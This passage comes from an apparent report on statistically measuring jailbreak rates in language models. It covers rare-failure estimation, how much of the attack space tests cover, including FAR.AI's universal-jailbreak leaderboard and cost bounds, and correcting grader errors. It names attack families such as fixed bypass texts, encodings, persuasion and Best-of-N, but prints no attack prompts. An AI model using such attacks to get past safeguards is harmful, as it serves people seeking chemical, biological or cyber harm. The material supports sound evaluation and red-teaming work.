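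In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and attacks found by automated search made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random set of 44 test prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the highest scores in the smaller set can't predict a kind of attack that the set doesn't contain. The smaller set can miss a type of prompt in the same way that a test with no failures can miss a harmful response.

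Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Each model's typical error, measured at the number of real prompts where its forecast did worst, was between a factor of 5 and a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size. The error can persist with larger test sets. On a similar measure for one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

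One paper proposes training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In its two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. The remedy is unusual, and a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so the paper recommends checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

### Making rare failures common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample from an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply. They then weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, the estimated rate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 0.01%. Their estimates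 matched direct counts while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

Their results also show that an accurate estimate for one prompt can reveal little about the next. They had another model reword each request 25 times without attempting an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is far too small for them to check by direct counting, but even a rise from one in 10,000 would be enormous. They report that estimates from some prompts predict the worst case among others well, but they split the reworded prompts at random, so versions of the same request appear in both groups.

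Importance sampling fails when the altered model rarely makes the original's mistakes. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore gradually reverse the effect of the model's safety training until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and how fast it is changing, then extrapolate back to the original model. With 1,024 graded responses for each estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. On longer pieces of code, their worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Importance sampling was nearly 80 times too low in one case. The tests covered only coding flaws in one 8-billion-parameter model with fixed prompts, so nobody knows yet whether the method would work as well for jailbreaks.

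Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor the model's internal state as it writes, without altering the model, and devote more of the sampling budget to unfinished responses that seem to be heading toward a harmful ending. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead predicts a minimum number of responses before the first unsafe one, which a provider could use to limit how often a user may repeat a prompt.

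No single estimator is best for every purpose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on very small models, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the behavior often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that used the models' internal activations tended to overestimate, but it performed best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as it should for catastrophic harms.

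Most of these methods need the model's weights or its token probabilities, which outside testers of a commercial service often can't get. The forecast by Jones and colleagues can work from sampled text alone, but it required 100 to 500 responses per prompt.

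## How much of the space of attacks is tested

The methods for measuring rare harms estimate how a model responds to prompts like those in the test, but attackers look for prompts unlike them. Every jailbreak rate depends on which attacks and goals are tested, and testers usually know even less about which attacks are missing than about which goals are.

### The average, the worst case and the cost of a search

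How much the gaps matter depends on what the estimate is for. Someone estimating the total harm from a model needs the average success rate of the attacks people actually use, weighted by how often each is tried. A developer worried about a single capable adversary needs the highest success rate of any existing attack. If attackers have limited time and money, the developer may also want to know how much of each it takes to find an attack that works.

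Leaving a family of attacks out of the test can only lower the measured worst case, because the highest value in part of a list can't exceed the highest value in the whole list. At best, the missing family is no stronger than the others and the worst case stays the same. The average can be wrong in either direction. If the missing family makes up a share w of real attempts, then

tested average − true average = w × (tested average − missing family's rate)

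Suppose the company's 12% is correct for the attacks it tested, but 30% of real attempts use other attacks. If these attempts use a new method that works 30% of the time, the true average success rate is 17.4%. If they use old prompts copied from forums that the developer has already patched against and that work 1% of the time, the average is 8.7%.

The estimated cost of jailbreaking a model can also be too high or too low. Adding useless attacks to a pool makes a random search through it slower and more expensive. Leaving out a strong attack makes the estimate too high for anyone who knows that attack.

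Leaving a single attack out of a test can greatly change the estimate. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the testers added the same short piece of text to every request. If a test used 20 attacks, 19 of which worked 0.3% of the time and one 99.4% of the time, the average success rate would be 5.3% with the strong attack and 0.3% without it. Neither figure describes the risk from someone who has the text.

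Using a fixed text also takes little skill. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that people can reuse such a text across many requests without changing it. Anyone can download the model's weights, and its developer cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

### FAR.AI's sample of combinations

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 has the most complete sampling design for attacks. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and developed a few themselves. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The other 44 add to the prompt, transform it or follow it up. Together they form more than 10⁸ valid combinations, called variants. The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly across the core strategies, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more.

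The pool is so large mainly because 21 of the techniques are optional extras that can each be on or off, which alone gives about two million patterns. Adding one more optional extra would roughly double the pool, so its size is weak evidence of how many of all possible attacks it covers. The 1,000 draws are a probability sample of the combinations, but the researchers chose the 67 techniques by judgment, and drawing more combinations cannot produce a variant that needs a technique they left out.

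Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 goals against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so Timm and colleagues filtered the variants in stages. They first tried each variant on eight goals in each of five domains, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A variant that succeeded on at least four of the eight went on to 24 new goals in that domain, where it again had to succeed on at least half. They then ran the variants that passed both stages on all 72 of the domain's goals, and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

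The first stage loses few good variants, since one that works on exactly 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing it. The final threshold separates strong variants from moderate ones fairly well. A variant with a true success rate of 65% has about a 5% chance of reaching 75% on 72 goals, while one with a true rate of 85% has a more than 99% chance. But a count of universal jailbreaks leaves out every variant that scores below the threshold. If all 1,000 random variants worked on 60% of a domain's goals, fewer than ten would pass the final stage.

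The table gives the number of variants that were universal in at least one domain, with 95% intervals for the random draws.

| Model | Of 1,000 random variants | Interval | Of 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |

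Timm and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which still work when the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. A Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no successes in n draws, the upper end of the confidence interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 1,000 draws this is 0.38%, close to the 0.3% from the rule of three. In a pool of 100 million variants, 0.38% is about 380,000 variants, so the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with a very large number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. There could be more outside it.

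An interval around the expert results would mean much less, because the red-teamer didn't draw the 500 variants at random from any population, and someone else would have put together a different set.

The share of universal jailbreaks depended more on how the variants were chosen than on which of the two weaker models was attacked. Having an expert red-teamer choose the variants, instead of choosing them at random, raised the share by a factor of 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5's share was 3.5 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's with random variants and 1.7 times with expert ones.

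Across the ten pairings of these two models and five domains, success rates from the random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helps exploit the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones. That conclusion is reasonable for this toolkit, but both searches used the same 67 techniques, so neither could have found a weakness that only other techniques expose.

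### What the cost estimate assumes

The leaderboard's headline costs, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages per universal jailbreak found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who tries variants in random order. This attacker tests each variant on eight goals, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. Roughly,

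cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations on one another. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number used by at least one of them, excluding techniques that all the jailbreaks use. For m equally effective jailbreaks with an average pairwise similarity of ρ, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same formula as the design effect for near-duplicate goals. Ten jailbreaks with an average similarity of 0.5 have a factor of 5.5, so they count as about 1.8 distinct ones (10 / 5.5).

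This correction is debatable in an estimate of how many variants an attacker must try. Someone drawing variants at random will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly, on average, as one of ten different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten similar jailbreaks with one patch.

The choice of cost measure can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks, Grok 4.5's cheapest domain. Under the single-attacker cost model, the same domain costs $206, the most expensive of the four in which Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks. The order of the AI models, however, stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

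When a search finds no universal jailbreak, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues assume the highest share of universal jailbreaks that the rule of three allows. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least about $14,200 to find one, if any exists. This bound covers only a random search through this pool. It is also about the same whether or not the attacker first does the cheap test on eight goals, although that test cuts the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $3,300 to $307. The minimum for an attacker who screens variants is therefore probably well below $14,200.

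### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All of FAR.AI's attacks are static, meaning the tester fixes the prompts in advance. An adaptive attack queries the target and revises the prompt based on the response until it works. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which is practical for a few prompts but not for 1,500 variants and hundreds of goals.

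Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defenses that passed static tests. They are also most useful against well-defended models, where Timm and colleagues say static attacks tend to plateau. Leaving out adaptive attacks therefore probably understates the vulnerability of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of the two weaker models. It also means the leaderboard can't show which of those two is safer, since both have a count of zero.

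As with public goals, a developer could train against the published techniques and raise its score without making its model more resistant to other attacks. The attacks that FAR.AI withheld could help detect this. If a new model resists the published techniques much better than its predecessor but does no better against equally strong unpublished ones, its developer has probably fitted the defenses to the published techniques.

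### One attack with many settings

Even an attack on the list may have dozens of settings, and papers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of what this hides. The variant sensitivity measure compares the best setting with the average one:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

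It is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one setting works. Union coverage is the share of goals that at least one setting reaches.

An automated rewriting attack was tested on 100 HarmBench goals, with three templates (instructions for the model that rewrites the prompts) and one to three rounds of rewriting. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best template achieved 69% of the goals after three rounds. The mean over all nine combinations of template and number of rounds was 39.7%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.425. After three rounds, the three templates together achieved 88% of the goals. Results varied much more across settings for an attack that disguises requests with an encoding. The best of its 36 settings achieved 81% of the goals and the mean was 16%, but the settings together achieved all of them.

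Union coverage suits a defender who expects attackers to try every setting. The mean is harder to interpret, because it describes actual attacks only if people use all the settings equally often. The mean also depends on which settings the researchers include. Many of the encoding attack's 36 settings never worked on Mistral-7B. If the grid had contained only the best row of six settings, the mean would have been 66% and the variant sensitivity 0.19 instead of 0.80.

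Union coverage also rises with the number of attempts, whether or not the settings differ usefully. Three templates give an attacker three chances at each goal. If success with one template were unrelated to success with the others, the three together would reach 49% of the goals after one round and 93% after three. The measured values were 48% and 88%, so the templates may not specialize in different goals. Three runs of the best template might have done as well, but Maple and colleagues did not test this. The extra goals are still a danger to a defender, but the gap between 69% and 88% may come largely from the counting rule and only partly from omitting the other templates.

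### Languages, conversations and the skill of testers

Timm and colleagues recommend that test suites include prompts in many languages. Their own toolkit treats translation as a transformation and allows at most one transformation per variant, so it can't combine translation with an encoding. They set this limit because chains of transformations tended to produce prompts the models could not parse. As models improve, such chains may become more useful to attackers, and a pool that excludes them will cover less of the space of attacks.

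Languages matter differently for the average and the worst case. The average should weight Swahili by its share of actual requests, because someone who writes in Swahili as their first language isn't using an attack. An attacker, however, will look for the language with the weakest safeguards. A rate measured only in English can overestimate or underestimate the average, but it can't overestimate the worst case across languages.

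Long conversations are another gap in testing. FAR.AI's variants use scripted follow-ups that don't change with the model's replies, whereas a person can keep responding to the model for dozens of turns.

The rewriting attack gives some indirect evidence on whether extra rounds help. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate for the three templates rose from 20% after one round to 59% after three. Three independent attempts at the one-round rates would have reached at most 49%, so rewriting seems to have helped more than repetition alone would have, although with 100 goals, chance could explain part of the difference. On Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, the rate rose from 31% to 67%, which repetition alone could produce.

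The results of tests with people depend on who takes part. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from public contests that offer prizes for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In one set of totals, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeded. A company that picked five of these participants at random would have a 22% chance of picking nobody who had ever succeeded. Some of those who failed probably gave up after a few messages, so the 26% reflects persistence as well as skill.

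The participants succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so a jailbreak that takes ten messages adds one success and ten attempts. This lowers the measured success rate of attacks that take many messages compared with those that take one. In the November 2026 contest, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates come from people who were competing for money and could adapt to each response, so they resemble a determined attacker more closely than FAR.AI's random draws do.

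### Estimating the attacks nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. One solution is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next catch is a new species ≈ species caught exactly once / total catches

Suppose analysts sorted the 157,308 contest successes into families and found 40 families with only one success each. The chance of the next success coming from a new family would then be about one in 3,900.

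Another method, capture–recapture, compares two separate searches. If one team finds n₁ species, another finds n₂, and m are in both lists, then

total number of species ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two red teams find 20 and 15 families of working attacks, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered.

Capture–recapture assumes that the searches are independent and that every attack family is about equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because red teams read the same papers and forums. Suppose 60 working families exist, but public forums discuss only 30 of them, and both teams look only there. One team could still find 20 families and the other 15, with 10 in common. The estimate would still be 30 families, which implies that the teams missed five, but they would actually have missed 35.

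The method also assumes that the population of attacks is fixed, but attackers invent new ones and developers patch old ones. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate species. FAR.AI's 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are 63 species if every combination counts separately, but at most 23 if variants with the same core strategy are grouped.

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require every attack family to be equally common, but it applies only to the next attack drawn from the same source. An estimate based on contest data predicts what similar participants would find next, which may differ from what a criminal group would find. An estimate based on FAR.AI's random draws could provide some information about the untested part of the pool, but none about techniques outside it.

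These methods could help bound the error in the average over attacks in use, but even with perfect data they can't bound the worst case. If new attack families account for one in 3,900 successes, leaving them out hardly changes the average, but one of them could still succeed on every goal.

### Evidence that would help

The random sample of misuse that providers could draw from their logs would also help estimate the average over attacks, if reviewers recorded each attempt's attack family. It would make the Good–Turing estimate more useful too, because the sampled attacks would come from real attackers.

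FAR.AI could use its existing data to learn something about the effect of omitted strategies by removing each of the 23 core strategies in turn and checking how far the highest success rate falls. If removing one strategy made a vulnerable model look safe, readers would have good reason to worry about strategies missing from the list. If the rate hardly changed, they could be more confident in the result, at least for missing strategies that resemble the listed ones.

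A test over time would be more convincing. FAR.AI could freeze its list of 67 techniques, and developers could keep the tested versions of their models available to researchers for a year. The researchers would record every new attack that broke one of these versions and check whether it was a combination of techniques on the list. If most were, the list would cover later attacks well. If an attack outside the list soon broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a count of zero would be poor evidence about the worst case.

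The cost estimate needs a test with adaptive attackers. Several independent teams could each get $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for one of the two strongest models. If some succeeded for much less than that, it would show that the lower bound does not apply to capable attackers. If all failed, they would have to attack a positive control on the same budget before anyone could judge how much the failures meant.

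## How grading mistakes change the rate

Even with the right goals and attacks, a test can report the wrong jailbreak rate if the grader makes mistakes. Statistical methods can estimate these mistakes and correct the rate for them, but the methods need human labels and can make comparisons between models less accurate when the grader's mistakes differ from one model to the next.

### Four kinds of grader

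Keyword graders cost almost nothing to run and always score the same text the same way. But they count nonsense as a successful jailbreak if it contains no refusal phrase, and they can miss real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a persuasion attack with a measured success rate of zero on every model under a keyword grader, but up to 43% on GPT models under a grader that examined the content.

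A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to give each response a risk score, and its mistakes depend on those examples. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier trained on pairs of responses in which people had marked the more helpful and harmless one. Among 150 responses to fictional framing, it found no successful jailbreaks, while a model grader with written instructions found 56.

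Those written instructions, or rubric, came from StrongREJECT, a 2024 project. The grader decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Then

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so a response with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness passes with 0.625, while one with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and fails. Under the rubric, the grader should choose the higher rating when unsure, ignore most disclaimers and treat irrelevant replies as refusals. The rubric doesn't cover correctness, so a confident recipe that would never work can get full marks.

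StrongREJECT refers to both a rubric that a model follows and a trained classifier. Evidence that one version is accurate is only weak evidence that the other is, or that a new model following the same rubric is. Nobody has checked the accuracy of the model that Nguyen and colleagues used. A model grader may also grade the same response differently when run again.

Human panels read the responses and rate them on a written scale. They are slow and expensive, and the work exposes people to unpleasant material, so researchers mostly use them to check the other three kinds of grader.

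### Two error rates and a floor

A grader can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own number. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader passes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. If the true rate is α, real successes contribute TPR × α to the measured rate, and failures contribute FPR × (1 − α):

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

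The second form shows that the measured rate can't fall below the FPR on average, however safe the model is. With a grader that has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 6%, a model with a true rate of 1% will score 6.7% on average, and nearly nine in ten of its recorded successes will be false. A model with a true rate of 50% will score only 40.5% on average. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at a true rate of about 19%. As models become safer, false positives make up a growing share of the successes that a fixed grader records.

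The formula also explains the earlier example, in which two equally unsafe models score 60% and 46% with a grader that is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues set the true rate at 50%, so accuracy is the average of the TPR and (1 − FPR). The accuracy and the measured rate together determine the grader's TPR and FPR on each model.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Expected rate |
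|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model Y | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The grader correctly flags more of the successful jailbreaks on Model Y, but it also wrongly flags more of the failed attempts. Its TPR exceeds its FPR by 60 points on both models, so their measured jailbreak rates would differ by 14 points whenever their true rates were equal. If neither model ever complied with a harmful request, the measured rate would still be 30% for Model Y and 16% for the other model.

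Chouldechova and colleagues point to a real case involving Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Two graders often mistook its characteristic way of responding safely for compliance. The researchers who noticed this rarely saw the same mistake on other models. There is also evidence that models used as graders favor their own text, which could distort comparisons that include those models.

### Changing the grader but not the responses

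The translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored 96.0% with the keyword grader, 62.7% with the trained classifier and 2.7% with the rubric grader. The rubric grader was the strictest of the three on these attacks, but on persuasion attacks it gave a much higher rate than the classifier, 52.7% against 6.7%.

These gaps may come partly from the researchers' use of a separate scoring model to pick which of several responses to a goal the classifier saw. The rubric grader, Qwen3-30B, had also written the persuasive prompts. Disagreement between the graders doesn't show which one is right, but the keyword grader was clearly wrong about the replies that only translated the request back into English.

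In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison using Garak, an open-source program that attacks a model and reports a success rate for each category of attack. They tested three models on 25 categories, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. Most of Garak's built-in graders apply fixed rules, such as keyword searches. The researchers also used Grok 4.1, a general-purpose model, to grade the same responses. Its grades differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. These results don't cover jailbreaks alone, because some of Garak's categories test for other failures, such as inventing software packages.

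Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to judge which grader was more accurate. Across the 22 categories, Garak's own graders matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. On requests for malware, Garak's graders matched it 21% of the time and Grok 95%. Garak's graders did better than Grok in four categories, so the best combination kept some of them. Replacing all of them with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

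Erez and colleagues report that jailbreak rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the grader. They calculated this figure as one minus the agreement between Grok and the reference, so it is a limit on how far a rate could move, not an observed shift. Two graders that disagree on 30 out of 100 responses will report the same rate if 15 disagreements go each way. By the same calculation, the limit would be higher, at about 40 points, in the category where Grok and the reference agreed least (59.5% of responses).

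### Graders against human readers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders with people on a much larger scale. The researchers tried 100 HarmBench goals on four open models, both without an attack and with four kinds of attack. A trained StrongREJECT classifier screened the output. People then rated 6,642 of the responses it had passed from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these responses, and paid labelers who had passed a ten-question quiz rated the rest.

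Only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) were harmful by this standard, so nearly four in five of the classifier's successes were false positives. The paper prints 78% beside the count of 1,437, but it also reports that ratings became rarer from 1 to 5, which is only possible with the lower figure. Some attacks supplied many more responses than others, so they count for more in the 22%.

The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was less than 60%. HarmBench's own classifier was right on 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the pass mark wouldn't have helped much. For one grader, the chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%,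 depending on the attack.

The paper's title overstates the problem, because a grader had already passed every response in the sample, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. If a grader marks 9,000 plain refusals with 99% accuracy and 1,000 difficult responses with 55% accuracy, its overall accuracy is about 95%. The high accuracy in earlier validation studies and the near-random accuracy here can therefore both be correct, although the difficult responses affect the attack success rate most.

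Correcting for false positives also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest uncorrected success rate. This attack sends many randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 per goal in this study. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by its precision, the share of the successes counted by the grader that people confirmed, and Best-of-N ranked last.

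The rate plausibly falls, but the size of the fall is doubtful because the rate is a share of goals, while the precision is a share of responses. If five responses to a goal pass, each with a 22% chance of being a real success, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%, provided the mistakes are independent. Multiplying by 22% would count that goal as 0.22 of a success rather than 0.71. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several passing responses per goal before counting the goal as a success. The correction also leaves out real successes that the first classifier rejected, because nobody read the rejected responses.

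Adding more graders has limited benefit because graders tend to make the same mistakes. One of four graders was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong about a response. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models matched their reference 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the best single model. Keeping only the 41 goals that graders handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, but a jailbreak rate measured on those goals describes only harms that are easy to grade.

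### What human readers disagree about

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Erez and colleagues compared their reference model with one reader, the paper's first author, on 200 responses and found 93% agreement.

Raw agreement flatters everyone when most responses are harmless, because two careless readers who pass hardly anything will also agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

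kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Erez and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85. Two readers who each call 22% of responses harmful at random will agree 66% of the time (0.22² + 0.78²), so the 95% agreement in the other study also corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85. That is good by the usual standards, but the rate could still be far off. Five percent of 6,642 labels is 332. If those were all harmless responses marked as harmful, the count of real successes would drop by 23%.

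Neither check was designed to study disagreement between people, and both compared readers who used the same criteria. Differences in criteria probably matter more than disagreement between readers who share them. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model meant to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. A security engineer who asked whether a criminal could use the code would count fewer responses as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the criterion should depend on the type of harm. Instructions for a crime may need to be correct to help anyone, while a harassing message does harm as soon as someone sends it.

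On subjects such as stereotyping and hate speech, Chouldechova and colleagues expect people to disagree about what counts as harm. Collecting more labels won't make graders agree if they hold different values. Suppose three experts read the same 200 responses and count 12, 16 and 22 successful jailbreaks. Their rates are 6%, 8% and 11%. It would be better to publish all three than to take a majority vote, which would produce a single rate and hide the spread.

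### False positives when any of K responses will do

The formula for success within K attempts also applies to a grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly passes a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a grader with a 1% error rate marks 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 attempts at each, even though the model never complied.

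Even when some attempts succeed, the estimate can be far too high if real successes are rarer than false positives. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the grader flags 75% of successes and 1% of failures. With 50 attempts per goal, attackers reach 4.9% of goals, but the expected measured rate is 42%.

Independent grading errors are the worst case. If the grader instead always misreads responses to the same 1% of goals and never makes a mistake on the others, the false rate stays at 1% for any K. Most graders probably fall between these two cases, so researchers need to check a grader on the whole best-of-K procedure as well as on single responses.

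Having an expert read the responses that the grader passed is a practical remedy. With 200 goals, the expert starts with at most 200 responses, one for each goal that the grader marked as reached. If a response is useless, the expert reads the next one that passed for the same goal. This removes false successes but can't recover successes that the grader missed.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

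A modest number of human labels can correct a one-attempt rate for both kinds of mistake. Suppose the company from the earlier examples collects 2,000 responses, and its grader passes 240 of them, or 12%. Experts label another 200 responses, drawn at random from the same model under the same attack, and the grader marks those too.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 12 | 4 | 16 |
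| Real failure | 11 | 173 | 184 |

The estimated TPR is 12/16, or 75%, and the FPR is 11/184, or 6.0%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (12 − 6.0) / (75 − 6.0) = 8.7%

Prediction-powered inference, published in 2023, skips the two error rates. It subtracts the grader's average error on the labeled responses, where the grader reported 11.5% and the experts 8%:

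corrected rate = 12% − (11.5% − 8%) = 8.5%

A tuned version starts from the experts' 8% and adds only a fraction λ of the difference between the grader's rates on the two sets. The best λ here is about 0.45, which gives 8% + 0.45 × (12% − 11.5%) = 8.2%. The three estimates are close, but their margins of error differ.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 12.0% | 10.6% to 13.4% |
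| 200 expert labels alone | 8.0% | 4.2% to 11.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.7% | 3.1% to 14.4% |
| Prediction-powered | 8.5% | 4.5% to 12.5% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 8.2% | 5.1% to 11.3% |

The grader alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes all the other estimates. Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the 200 labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, Rogan–Gladen always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect. They also show that for pass-or-fail grades, no standard method beats the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

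The tuned version gives the same margin of error as about 290 expert labels would on their own, so grading 2,000 responses was worth about 90 extra labels. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', the margin of error with m expert labels can never be smaller than m/(1 − ρ²) expert labels would give on their own. In this example ρ is 0.59, so the limit is about 305 labels, however many responses the grader scores.

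The company could get a more precise estimate by choosing which responses the experts read. Suppose the experts label 100 of the 240 passes and find 52 real successes, then label 100 of the 1,760 fails and find 2. The estimate is 0.12 × 52% + 0.88 × 2% = 8.0%, with a margin of 2.7 points instead of 3.1 for the same number of labels. If they had read only the passes, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the estimate would have been 6.2%.

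Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real data in which people had chosen between two chatbot answers. They kept 10% of the human choices as labels and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. In some cases the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide. Each set had fewer than 500 comparisons, so the corrections relied on only about 50 labels.

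### When a correction makes the rate worse

Reusing a grader's error rates from one model to correct another model's results saves money on labels, but it can make comparisons less accurate. Models X and Y are equally unsafe, but their measured rates are 46% and 60%. Suppose the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on Model Y, and someone uses those figures to correct both rates. Model Y's rate becomes (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%, which is correct. Model X's becomes (46 − 30)/(90 − 30), or about 27%. The correction therefore widens the false gap between the models from 14 percentage points to 23.

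*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting for grading mistakes made a comparison between two models less accurate. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw grades showed it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, showed it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which also needs labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

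The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a TPR only 9 points above its FPR. Rogan–Gladen divides by that difference, so a 2-point error in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by about 21 points. The tuned method is less affected because its λ shrinks toward zero as the grader gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. Fiedler recommends that researchers publish TPR − FPR for each model, and how much it differs between models, with confidence intervals. A small difference between models doesn't guarantee that shared error rates are safe to use, since they also produced a false gap on mathematics questions where these checks looked fairly good.

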